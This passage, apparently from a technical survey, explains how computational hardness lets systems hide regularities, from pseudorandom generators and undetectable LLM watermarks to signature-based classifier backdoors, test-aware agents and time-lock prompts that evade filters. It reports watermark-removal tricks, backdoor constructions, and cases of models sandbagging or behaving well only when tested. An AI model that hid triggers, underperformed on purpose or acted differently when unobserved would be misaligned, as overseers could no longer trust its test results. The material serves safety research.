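If *X* is either 010101… or 101010…, with equal probability, its time-bounded entropy and epiplexity are both small. If *X* is *n* coin tosses, its time-bounded entropy is *n* bits, but its epiplexity is tiny because a program that assigns every string the same probability is very short.

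Their Theorem 9 concerns a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random seed of *k* bits, written *U*ₖ, to *n* bits. For observers who run in polynomial time,

$$n-2-n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le n+c, \qquad S_{\mathrm{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c+n\varepsilon(k),$$

where ε(*k*) is the advantage an efficient tester can have against the generator and *c* is a constant.

If a generator grows a million bits from a 256-bit seed, the output's Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is at most 256 bits, because there are at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. That measure doesn't depend on computing time. But if no efficient tester can tell the output from random bits with an advantage of more than one in a trillion, the time-bounded entropy is at least about 999,998 bits. An efficient observer therefore sees almost no structure in the output, even though the seed determines every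 bit.

A short counting argument gives the same lower bound. A model *P* can shorten at most a share 2⁻ᵗ of all strings by *t* bits or more, because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If *P* did this much more often for the generator's outputs, checking whether it saves *t* bits would distinguish them from random strings. So *P* can save *t* bits or more on at most a share 2⁻ᵗ + ε of the outputs, where ε is the best advantage any test can get within a stated number of steps. Adding these shares for *t* from 0 to *n* − 1 gives an average saving of at most 2 + *n*ε bits. The theorem is about seeds of growing length, but with ε defined this way, the counting also works for a 256-bit seed.

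An observer who had the seed could describe all million bits in little more than 256 bits, because the seed and the generator's program are enough to reproduce them quickly. Each output therefore has a short description from which it can be quickly reproduced, but an efficient observer who sees only the output cannot find that description.

Finzi and colleagues also trained neural networks on data from elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and its two neighbours' values. The networks had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. They learned rule 15 quickly, kept improving on rule 54 as training went on, and made no progress on rule 30. Yet under all three rules the first row determines the last, so an observer with unlimited time would have no uncertainty about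 the result.

The failure on rule 30 is much weaker evidence than Theorem 9, because it covers only one kind of learner with one training budget, and a better method might find structure that these networks missed. Another network learned to predict the last row from the first when rule 30 ran for only eight steps. When it had to work backwards from the last row, its predictions remained worse than those of an observer with unlimited computing power. Multiplying numbers is likewise easier than factoring their product, and all the hidden regularities in this section depend on this kind of difference between working forwards and backwards.

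### What does this kind of hiding assume?

Bogdanov and Rosen state the theorem that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to make a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, and the tree then turns the generator into a pseudorandom function. The converse is easier to prove. Suppose pseudorandom functions exist, and consider the function that takes a key and outputs a long list of the answers that the key produces. If an efficient method could invert this function, a tester could ask the questions on the list, run the method on the answers and check whether the key it returns reproduces them. The check would succeed for *F*ₛ and almost never for a random function, so the tester could tell the two apart. Pseudorandomness rules this out, so the function from keys to answers must be one-way.

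In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed that many other cryptographic tasks, including encryption with a shared secret key, require one-way functions. If no one-way functions exist, all of these tasks are impossible by any method.

Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin then considered an observer who wants to predict instead of decrypt. The observer sees the beginning of the output of an efficient process that tosses coins, and has to produce a continuation with the right probabilities. If one-way functions exist, this is sometimes infeasible, because someone who could continue the output of a pseudorandom generator could also tell it from random bits. If they don't exist, an efficient method can do it for every such process. The method is to treat the process as a function from coin tosses to outputs, work backwards to a fair sample of the tosses that could have produced the beginning,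 and run the process forward from there.

Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum extended this in 2006 to systems whose behaviour changes as they interact. In "Learning to Impersonate", Alice recognises Bob by a secret they share. Eve watches them and then tries to impersonate Bob. With unlimited computing power, she can always learn to do so from a number of observations roughly proportional to the length of the secret. Naor and Rothblum proved that an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

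Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a problem that involves no secrets or conversations is mildly hard on average. The problem is to compute *K*ᵗ(*x*), the length of the shortest program that prints a string *x* within a time limit *t*, which depends on the length of *x*. A string with a pattern that a fast program can reproduce has a small *K*ᵗ. "Mildly hard on average" means that, for some polynomial *p*, every efficient algorithm gets *K*ᵗ wrong for at least a share 1/*p*(*n*) of all *n*-bit strings, for all large enough *n*. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) makes explicit that the same *p* must work for every algorithm.

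The proof that hardness of *K*ᵗ gives a one-way function uses a function with two inputs, a number ℓ and a long string. The function runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for the allowed time, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Someone who could invert this function could find *K*ᵗ(*z*) by looking for a program of length 1 that prints *z*, then one of length 2, and so on until the inversion succeeded. The inverter only has to work most of the time, because *K*ᵗ only has to be computed correctly for most strings. So if *K*ᵗ is hard in the required sense, no such inverter exists.

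For the other direction, suppose one-way functions exist, which implies that pseudorandom generators do too. A generator's outputs have short, fast descriptions, while random strings almost never do, so a method that always computed *K*ᵗ correctly would tell them apart. A method that occasionally fails might not, because the outputs are usually such a tiny share of all strings that it could fail on every one of them. Liu and Pass solve this problem with a generator that lengthens its seed by only a few bits and keeps almost all of its randomness. Its outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that a method that rarely fails can't fail on all of them.

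Liu and Pass call the hardness mild because an algorithm can do very well on random strings without ever finding a pattern. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string, so an algorithm that always reports the full length is within about ten bits nearly every time. They also proved that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do more than slightly better. The hard part is recognising the few strings that have a short description.

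Together, the theorems mean, roughly, that an efficient system can hide a rule from every efficient observer if and only if one-way functions exist. But the theorems describe growing problem sizes, and even if one-way functions did not exist, the methods for inverting a given function might work at infinitely many sizes without working at all of them. They also concern averages over random keys or inputs, so a system with a badly chosen key may be easy to break. And if one-way functions do exist, then some systems hide their rules this well, but a particular system might not.

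Hiding can also be useful when the gap in required work is smaller. In 1978 Ralph Merkle published a way for two people to agree on a secret while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. One person sends *N* puzzles, each of which takes about *N* steps to solve and contains a secret key and an identifying number. The other solves one at random and announces its number, so both know which key to use. The eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle contains that number and has to solve about half of them, which takes about *N*²/2 steps. If *N* is a billion and each computer does a billion steps a second, the two people need about a second each and the eavesdropper needs about 16 years. An eavesdropper with a thousand times more computing power needs about six days.

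Finzi and colleagues mention Merkle's quadratic gap and others that depend on how many steps a computation must do in sequence. They suspect that these gaps matter more in machine learning than in cryptography, because neural networks also have limited depth and running time. But their theorems cover only the gap between polynomial time and anything longer.

### A watermark that only the key holder can read

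Some uses of this kind of hiding are helpful. Language models write by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) replace most of the randomness in these draws with a pseudorandom function that uses a secret key. Anyone with the key can then recognise the model's text, but nobody else can efficiently distinguish it from the unmarked model's text.

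The watermarking scheme first translates each token into bits, about 17 per token for GPT-4. At each position *j*, the model gives some probability *p*ⱼ that the next bit is a 1. An unmarked model could draw a random number *u*ⱼ between 0 and 1 and write a 1 if *u*ⱼ is at most *p*ⱼ. The marked model follows the same rule but gets *u*ⱼ from the pseudorandom function. To any efficient reader without the key, the values of *u*ⱼ look random, so the bits appear to come out with the usual probabilities.

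The key holder can recompute each *u*ⱼ and check whether the text follows it. The detector gives each bit *x*ⱼ a score:

$$s(x_j,u_j)=\begin{cases}\ln\frac{1}{u_j} & \text{if } x_j=1,\\[4pt] \ln\frac{1}{1-u_j} & \text{if } x_j=0.\end{cases}$$

The detector can score text without the prompt or the model. The average score per position is 1 in text unrelated to the key and 1 + ln 2 · *H*(*p*ⱼ) in marked text, where *H*(*p*ⱼ) is the entropy of the model's choice at that position. This entropy is highest, at one bit, when the choice is even. Over 1,000 even choices, marked text scores about 1,693 on average and unrelated text about 1,000, give or take about 32.

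If *u*ⱼ depended only on the position, the model would give the same reply every time someone repeated a prompt, and users would soon notice. Christ and colleagues therefore let the model write the opening of each reply with real randomness. The program tracks the probability of the opening. Once that is so low that the same opening will in practice never come up again, the program feeds the opening to the pseudorandom function along with the key. Someone with the key, the model and the prompt could then compute the rest of the reply, bit for bit, from those first few words. The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tries every possible place.

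Christ and colleagues prove that an efficient tester cannot tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it can send any prompts it likes to both. This guarantee extends to the quality of the text. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks, points out that any efficient measure of quality on which the two models differed could be used to detect the watermark.

A tester with unlimited computing time could tell the two models apart by collecting replies from both and, for every possible key, counting how many replies from each the detector would accept. For a 128-bit key and a detector that recognises nearly every marked reply, the proof requires about 1,300 replies from each model, which anyone could collect, but it also requires trying all 2¹²⁸ keys.

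The watermark works only if the model has choices to make. If a prompt has only one possible reply, any change to it would be obvious. Christ and colleagues measure the room for choice by the empirical entropy of a reply, which is log₂(1/*p*) for a reply of probability *p*, or roughly the number of random bits the model used to produce it. At most 1,024 replies to a prompt can have an empirical entropy of ten bits or less, so a tester could repeat the prompt often enough to measure how frequently each appears and compare the results with the original model. If the watermark marks replies with an empirical entropy of at most *t* bits, a tester can detect it with a number of queries exponential in *t*.

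High average entropy doesn't guarantee that every output can carry a watermark. A model might reply with a single fixed word 99% of the time and with a very long random string otherwise. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, but the watermark can appear only in the occasional long reply. The total entropy needed for detection also grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long needs only twice as much entropy in total, or half as much per bit of text.

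Users can remove the watermark without detecting it first. They can ask the model to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis, which destroys the sequence the detector relies on. If the model lets them specify how a reply begins, they can also request the reply one token at a time, because a single token has too little entropy to carry the watermark. Christ and colleagues calculated that, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, this second method would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token reply from $0.48 to about $960.

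*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes tests that expose several other watermarks by prompting for low-entropy text. It notes that the scheme of Christ and colleagues had not yet been validated experimentally and might be too slow to be practical. That scheme is also fragile, because detection requires a large block of text to survive unchanged. Later schemes tolerate more editing but need more entropy in each token. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) reduces that requirement to one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens. Its watermark survives random substitutions of almost half of the tokens. The watermark's undetectability depends on a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions, namely that learning noisy parities from random examples is hard even for algorithms allowed somewhat more than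 polynomial time.

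## Can a rare behaviour be placed where no efficient search will find it?

This kind of watermark is present throughout a long reply. A system can also behave normally almost everywhere and deviate only on inputs that the holder of a secret key can produce. The one-exception version of the small system is a crude example. Whoever chose the secret number can enter it at any time, but so can anyone who reads it in the program or sees somebody type it in, and digital signatures remove both weaknesses.

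### Easy to check, infeasible to forge

A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. The signer generates two keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The signer can sign any message with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check whether a signature belongs to a message. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes the check. Copying an old signature onto a new message doesn't work, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

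Suppose, for example, that the signer publishes the number 33 and the rule that a signature is valid if its cube leaves the message as the remainder when divided by 33. Then 14 is a valid signature for the message 5, because 14³ is 2,744, which is 83 × 33 + 5. A signer who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that taking the seventh power reverses the cubing, and so find the signature 14 as the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 33. If the signer replaces 33 with a 600-digit product of two suitable primes, checking a signature still takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to find the signature of a given message without the factors. This is an example of the RSA function, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman.

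This raw scheme isn't secure, because a forger can choose a signature first and cube it to get the matching message. For example, 2 is a valid signature for the message 8. The forger has little control over the message's content, but *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) set a standard that rules out even this kind of forgery. Under that standard, an attacker who has obtained signatures on any messages it chooses must still be unable to sign another. Practical RSA schemes therefore scramble the message with a public hash function before signing it.

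The theorem below uses a slightly stronger standard, under which a new signature on an old message also counts as a forgery. Write *vk* for the public verification key and (*m*, *σ*) for the message and signature that the attacker finally outputs. For every efficient attacker,

$$\Pr\bigl[\mathrm{Verify}(vk,m,\sigma)=\text{accept and } (m,\sigma)\text{ is new}\bigr]\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

In 1989 Moni Naor and Moti Yung showed how to build digital signatures from certain one-way functions, and in 1990 John Rompel showed how to build them from any one-way function. Signatures need some assumption like the existence of one-way functions, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

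### Finding a difference would mean forging a signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company may have a secret way to turn a refusal into an approval by changing a few unimportant bits of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

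Such a hidden mechanism is called a backdoor. The dishonest company returns an altered classifier *h̃* in place of the honestly trained *h* and keeps a key that can turn an input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ to which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if the two classifiers are computationally indistinguishable to testers who can only query them.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a counterpart with a black-box undetectable backdoor. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) call the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption. Their own backdoors stay hidden in some networks even from a tester who can read every weight.

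In the proof, *h̃* gives the same answer as *h* unless the input contains a message and a valid signature for it. A tester therefore gets the same answers from both classifiers until one of its queries contains a valid signature. So if an efficient tester can tell them apart with advantage δ, the probability that at least one of its queries contains a valid signature must be at least δ.

A forger who has only the public key can now make use of this tester. The forger runs it, answers its queries with *h*, and checks every query for a valid signature. If one passes the check, the forger has a forgery. Therefore

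$$\delta\le\Pr[\text{the forger succeeds}]\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The argument makes no assumption about how the tester chooses its queries. It also gives a better concrete bound than the proof for pseudorandom functions, which lost a factor of *nq* for *q* queries because there was no way to tell which of the many strings had exposed the system. This proof avoids that loss because the forger can check each query. If nobody can forge a signature with probability above 2⁻⁸⁰ in the time needed to run the tester, answer its queries and check them, then δ is at most about 10⁻²⁴, whether the tester makes a thousand queries in that time or a billion.

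The theorem also implies that *h̃* cannot do noticeably worse than *h* on ordinary loan applications, because the bank could then tell them apart by measuring accuracy. So the altered classifier must pass the bank's validation test about as often as the honest one would.

### What do signatures add to a secret trigger?

Part of this doesn't need cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler construction that uses a checksum, a short summary computed from the whole input. The altered classifier differs from the original only on inputs whose *n*-bit checksum equals a secret random string. A tester who doesn't know the string has too few queries to find such an input, as with the one-exception version.

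Yet anyone who knows the secret string can make any input match it by changing at most *n* of the input's coordinates. Matching inputs can therefore be extremely rare even though every input is close to one. For example, only one in 2⁵¹² million-bit strings ends in a particular sequence of 512 bits, but changing at most 512 bits makes any million-bit string end in that sequence.

The signature version has the same property. If signatures are *n* bits long, the altered input differs from the original in at most *n* + 1 bits, including one that selects the answer. For a million-bit input and a 512-bit signature, that is at most about one bit in 2,000. A tester who searches near an ordinary input is therefore looking in the right area, but there are 2⁵¹² possible signatures to try.

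The two versions differ once the tester learns the rule. Anyone who discovers the secret string in the checksum version can produce as many differing inputs as they like. In the signature version, the tester can know the rule, the public key and the full description of *h̃* and still be unable to find an input on which *h̃* differs from *h*. The proof covers this case, because the forger has the public key and *h*, which is everything needed to write out *h̃*. Someone who reads the program may well notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide, but noticing it doesn't enable them to produce a valid signature.

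A tester with the public key and unlimited computing power could try signatures on its own machine until one passed, then send a single query. An efficient tester with the key lacks the computing power for this search. Without the key, a tester can't check signatures privately and has to send a query for each guess.

In the checksum version, anyone who knows how the checksum works can work out the secret string from one altered input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature backdoor, by contrast, is "non-replicable", which means that seeing altered inputs doesn't help an efficient observer produce new ones. Any new one with a valid signature would be a forgery. An observer might still find a nearby pair of inputs that *h* itself treats differently, but the examples wouldn't have helped, because the observer could have generated a fresh pair of keys, made practice examples with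 them and found the same weakness in *h*.

### Can a tester certify that a classifier is robust?

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but receives a different answer. Such inputs are common in trained classifiers, and researchers have developed training methods meant to rule them out within a given distance. Any such guarantee has to be limited to ordinary inputs, because a classifier that never gave neighbouring bit strings different answers would give every input the same answer.

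Suppose a training procedure produces classifiers with no adversarial examples near ordinary inputs. By the theorem, another procedure produces classifiers that look the same to every efficient black-box tester but have an adversarial example near every input. If such a tester approves the robust classifiers 99% of the time, it must approve the altered ones at least 99% of the time, minus a negligible amount. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this applies to any robust training method, including those not yet invented.

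This rules out a certificate that no adversarial examples *exist*, but a certifier might still show that outsiders can't *find* any. If an outsider finds two nearby inputs that *h̃* classifies differently, *h* also classifies them differently unless one of them contains a forged signature. So for everyone without the key, the altered classifier is practically as robust as the original. In 2020 Sanjam Garg and colleagues used signatures to protect classifiers, by constructing tasks in which adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them. But the danger to the bank comes from the company that trained the classifier and kept the key.

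The bank may be able to reduce that danger without finding the backdoor. One method, randomised smoothing, replaces the system's answer to an input with an average of its answers to randomly altered copies of that input. If two inputs differ by much less than these alterations, they get almost the same average, whatever the builder has done. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for systems that output a number in a fixed range, such as a credit score. Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly if the correct answer changes gradually from one input to the next. But larger alterations blur the answers more, and a builder who knows the size of the alterations can design a backdoor that relies on bigger changes to the input.

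A builder who wants to control the answer to one input can also corrupt the whole region around it, so that the average is wrong too. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by spreading its queries over the whole range of ordinary inputs. The self-corrector for parities described earlier works the same way. Its two queries look like any other random inputs, so they almost never trigger the backdoor, even if *x* itself would.

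This removes the backdoor's effect using only black-box access, and nobody has to detect the backdoor first. The user doesn't need to assume anything about the system's inner workings, only that it is accurate on average, which ordinary testing can check. However, the user must know something about the mathematical structure of the correct answers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* covers cases where they are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain functions of bits, including small decision trees, and it describes the results as preliminary evidence that similar methods could work on real systems. It offers no method for tasks whose correct answers have no known mathematical structure.

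### Would a one-way function with a trapdoor be enough?

Srivastava tries to derive a similar limit from a trapdoor one-way function, which only someone who holds a secret, called the trapdoor, can invert efficiently. The standard candidate is the RSA function, whose trapdoor is the two prime factors of its modulus. Theorem 7.3 in Srivastava's preprint also concerns the mismatch between testing and use. The triggers Srivastava scattered with a hash function were, on average, as rare in use as in testing, but in this theorem someone with the trapdoor can make every input in use a trigger.

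Each input to Srivastava's system is a pair (*x*, π) of *n*-bit strings. The pair is a trigger if

$$f_s(\pi)=x,$$

where *f*ₛ is the trapdoor function with index *s*. If a tester draws both strings at random, the chance of a trigger is 2⁻ⁿ. In use, the party with the trapdoor takes each *x* and works out a matching π, so the unsafe behaviour occurs every time. The theorem states that no efficient tester without the trapdoor can tell this system from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage.

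The string π plays the same role as a raw RSA signature on *x* and has the same weakness. A tester who can compute *f*ₛ can choose any π, calculate *x* and submit the pair. Srivastava acknowledges this and assumes that the tester doesn't know *s* and has no other way to evaluate *f*ₛ. This is a strong condition, because one-wayness normally holds even against people who can compute the function, while here the tester can't even know the rule it is testing for.

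Even with this condition, one-wayness isn't enough to complete the proof. Srivastava argues that a tester can't find a trigger by inverting *f*ₛ, computing it forwards or guessing at random, but there may be other ways to find one. The RSA function maps 1 to 1 under every key, because every power of 1 is 1. A tester who has never seen the key can therefore submit the pair (1, 1) and distinguish the unsafe system from the safe one with a single query. The function can still be one-way, because a one-way function only has to be hard to invert on random inputs.

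Choosing a different trapdoor function doesn't necessarily solve the problem. From any such function on strings of bits, we can make another:

$$g_s(\pi)=f_s(\pi)\oplus f_s(0).$$

This function always maps the all-zero string to itself. It is also as hard to invert as *f*ₛ, because anyone who knows *s* can compute *f*ₛ(0) and add or remove it. One-wayness therefore doesn't rule out a trigger that everyone knows in advance. Srivastava could repair the proof by also assuming that no efficient tester without *s* can produce any pair that satisfies the rule.

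Signatures need neither the secret rule nor this extra assumption. The definition of a forgery already allows the attacker to know the checking rule, and it excludes every new valid pair, including any the attacker knew beforehand or derived from the signature. The proof also doesn't need a list of possible attacks, because it turns any successful tester into a forger.

The signature argument also yields Srivastava's conclusion. If each input is a message paired with a signature, and whoever supplies the inputs in use signs every message, then every input in use is a trigger, but an efficient tester without the signing key will almost certainly never find one. This requires only one-way functions, and it holds even if the tester knows the rule that defines a trigger. The rule can be public because the black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues uses signatures, although Srivastava describes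 their backdoors as based on pseudorandom functions.

The theorem shows that such systems can exist, but it does not show that training produces them. In the proof, someone deliberately adds the signature check to a finished classifier. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned training labels alone could not install a check that is too hard to learn from examples, because any training procedure that managed it would be an efficient way to learn the check.

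## When does a regularity that no efficient test can see do harm?

Without the key, no efficient tester can detect either the watermark of Christ and colleagues or the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. The watermark does its readers no harm, but the backdoor could cost a bank a lot of money. A short calculation shows why they differ.

Suppose a tester draws *m* inputs independently from the same source as the inputs in use, and can recognise a harmful output. Write *p* for the share of these inputs on which the system does harm. By the sampling rule, *m* clean runs show with confidence 1 − η that

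$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{m}.$$

The rule's bound holds no matter how the system computes its outputs, even if a secret key determines every one of them.

For example, suppose a bank's chatbot answers two million questions a month. A tester puts 30,000 randomly chosen questions to it and finds no harmful reply. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that at most one reply in 10,000 is harmful, or about 200 a month. This limit is the same even if the vendor has secretly used a keyed rule to choose the wording of every reply.

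This test can therefore miss harm from a hidden regularity only if the inputs in use include some that the tester cannot reproduce, or if the tester cannot recognise the harm that the outputs do.

A tester who falls a little short on either count gets a weaker bound. Suppose no kind of harmful input is more than *w* times as common in use as in the test, and the tester recognises at least a share *r* of every kind of harmful output. Then

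$$p \le \frac{w}{r}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{m}.$$

With *w* = 10 and *r* = ½, the 200 harmful replies become 4,000. With a signature trigger, *w* is so large that the bound is useless. If a key holder waits until the test is over and then sends 1% of the chatbot's messages, the chatbot could give 20,000 harmful replies a month.

The same two conditions limit the harm that an undetectable change to a system can do. If a tester can efficiently draw inputs from real use and efficiently recognise harm, any noticeable rise in the harm rate would reveal the change, just as a loss of accuracy would have exposed the bank's altered classifier.

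### Situations that are easier to recognise than to stage

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a deliberately contrived example of an input that a tester can't reproduce. It concerns adversarial training, in which a second model searches for inputs that make the first behave unacceptably, and the developer penalises the first model for each failure. Suppose the first model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge and that nobody is known to have factored. The first model can check the factors with one multiplication, but the second has no feasible way to find them, so training never penalises the bad behaviour. If somebody later builds a large quantum computer and publishes the factors, any user can trigger the bad behaviour.

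Until then, the behaviour harms nobody. But a computation that is infeasible for the tester today may be easy for somebody else, or become easy for everyone.

Ordinary situations can also be easy for a system to recognize but hard for a tester to fake. A payment system can easily check the bank's signature on an order, but a tester without the bank's key can't forge one. The bank can sign some test orders, so the tester doesn't need more computing power. Next year's news is harder to fake, because a tester would have to invent thousands of reports that agree with one another, while a system might need to find only one contradiction to conclude that they are fake. Nobody has proved that the gap in difficulty between detecting fake reports and writing convincing ones is as wide as the gap between multiplying and factoring, and better simulations may narrow it.

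Christiano also suggested letting the second model describe a situation instead of producing it, for instance "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". The developer would then have to work out how the first model would behave if the description were true. Since nobody can run the first model on such an input, this requires some analysis of that model's internals.

### Systems that react to signs of a test

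A tester may copy a user's question exactly but still include clues that it is a test, such as an invented company name or an implausible date. The input includes everything the system receives, so these clues are another way test inputs differ from those in real use.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with agents that cross a 10-by-10 grid containing deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around a bridge, but only half of the layouts in use have them. Three agents pass the test. The first avoids the lava everywhere, the second steers by the guardrails and fails without them, and the third takes a dangerous shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails.

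Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers any such case. It assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of interactions, that a system may respond to clues about the test, and that two possible systems behave identically in every observed interaction but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test confined to those interactions can tell the two systems apart. The proof uses no cryptography and is short because the last assumption makes the two systems' records identical. More computing power wouldn't help, but a wider test might, since a few layouts without guardrails would expose both unsafe agents. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and accepts that tests can still show how a system behaves within the range they cover.

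A system can change its behaviour only as far as its observations allow it to tell test from use. Santos-Grueiro expresses this as

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

*V* is the largest difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and in use. *I* measures how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is being tested or used, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), if both are equally likely at the start. If a clue lets the system guess correctly 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.02 and *V* is at most 0.2, so a behaviour that appears in 40% of tests could appear in 60% of uses.

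A small value of *I* gives little reassurance when harm is rare. Suppose a clue never appears in tests but appears in one real use in 1,000. The clue carries only about 0.00035 nats of information, yet a system that misbehaved whenever it appeared would pass every test and misbehave about 1,000 times in a million uses.

Kovařík and colleagues consider a system that plans around its tests. In their example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it passes, uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant scores a point each time it writes insecure code in use. If it can't distinguish tests from use, it has to sabotage both at the same rate. The best rate is about one in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, an average of ten successes. Including the times it fails the tests, the average is fewer than four. So even against a strategic opponent, tests that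 look exactly like real use catch many saboteurs and limit how often the rest succeed.

The outcome changes if some real uses contain a giveaway that could never appear in a test. Kovařík and colleagues show that the assistant's best strategy may then be to behave perfectly until it sees one. With the numbers above, a giveaway in 1% of real uses would be enough. The assistant would pass every test and then write about 100 pieces of insecure code, even if more tests were added.

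Giveaways in the tests can be less damaging. If most tests contain one and few real uses do, an assistant that finds no giveaway has evidence that it is in real use. It may then misbehave in the tests that lack a giveaway, where the tester can catch it.

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example in which documentation told Anthropic's Claude 3.7 that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted correct ones. In 2025, they described models' scores on benchmarks of this ability as non-trivial but not particularly impressive.

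More recent experiments suggest that this kind of knowledge affects results. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts about evaluation procedures, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks (cited in Großmann 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*). Kale and colleagues found that monitoring became less reliable when agents knew someone was observing them. These findings don't establish how often frontier models notice tests, and any such figure would depend on how realistic the tests were. The model of Kovařík and colleagues suggests that testers should also measure how often a system can be sure it is *not* in a test.

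### Can a filter recognise harm with less computing power than the model?

A tester with realistic inputs still has to recognise harm in the outputs. Companies face the same problem when they put filters around a language model to block dangerous requests or replies. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models defeat every filter of certain kinds.

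Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns prompt filters, which must decide whether to let a prompt through before the model answers. They assume the filter has much less computing time than the model, since a company with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model. The filter must also let ordinary prompts through. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones.

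The proof requires time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a puzzle in which the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by a product of two primes. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. The maker, who knows the primes, has a shortcut. For example, squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, which leaves the remainder 16 when divided by 33. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate that the remainders repeat every 20 powers, replace the exponent 1,024 with 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 without squaring ten times.

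Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to conceal a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt. If the puzzle takes a minute to solve, a filter with one second per prompt can't detect the request, but a model with several minutes can read it and act on it. They also prove that two other versions work against filters with any polynomial running time. In one, the sender and the model share a secret key, and the proof needs only one-way functions. In the other, the sender uses the model's public key, which the filter may also know, and the proof needs public-key encryption.

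A filter that rewrites prompts instead of blocking them can fail too. Ball and colleagues show that an attacker can turn a watermark that survives a certain kind of editing into a hidden request that survives the same editing.

All of these proofs use a model that looks for hidden requests and obeys them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may be contrived, but point out that flaws in cryptographic systems have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which thieves took more than $60 million. Even under the prompt theorems, though, anyone can still read the model's answer. Ball and colleagues note that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, a filter that blocks them is trivial to build.

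Ball and colleagues therefore prove another theorem about answers whose harm is hard to recognise. An imaginary judge, which represents an answer's effects in the world, decides how harmful the answer is. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the judge. For every harmless model, they construct a second model and a judge that counts the second model's answers as harmful. No efficient filter can tell these answers from the harmless model's, even one with more computing time than either model. This proof also relies on time-lock puzzles.

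The judge in the proof unlocks what the answer conceals, so the theorem applies directly only to harm that depends on something equally well hidden. Ball and colleagues motivate the theorem with a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A filter might miss this in the text, but a regulator might detect it later by comparing the accepted and rejected clients. Similarly, a security flaw can be hard to spot in a program even though the resulting break-in is obvious. Testers who can wait for the consequences, or simulate them well enough, can sometimes recognise harm that nobody could see in the output.

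Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Their theorems show only that filters cannot protect against every possible model, so a filter may still work well for the model a company actually uses.

### Predictions that pass every test in a class

Two members of the same team, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum, had earlier worked on a more encouraging idea with Cynthia Dwork, Michael Kim and Gal Yona. In their 2021 paper "Outcome Indistinguishability", the five studied when a prediction is good enough that no test in a chosen class can find fault with it.

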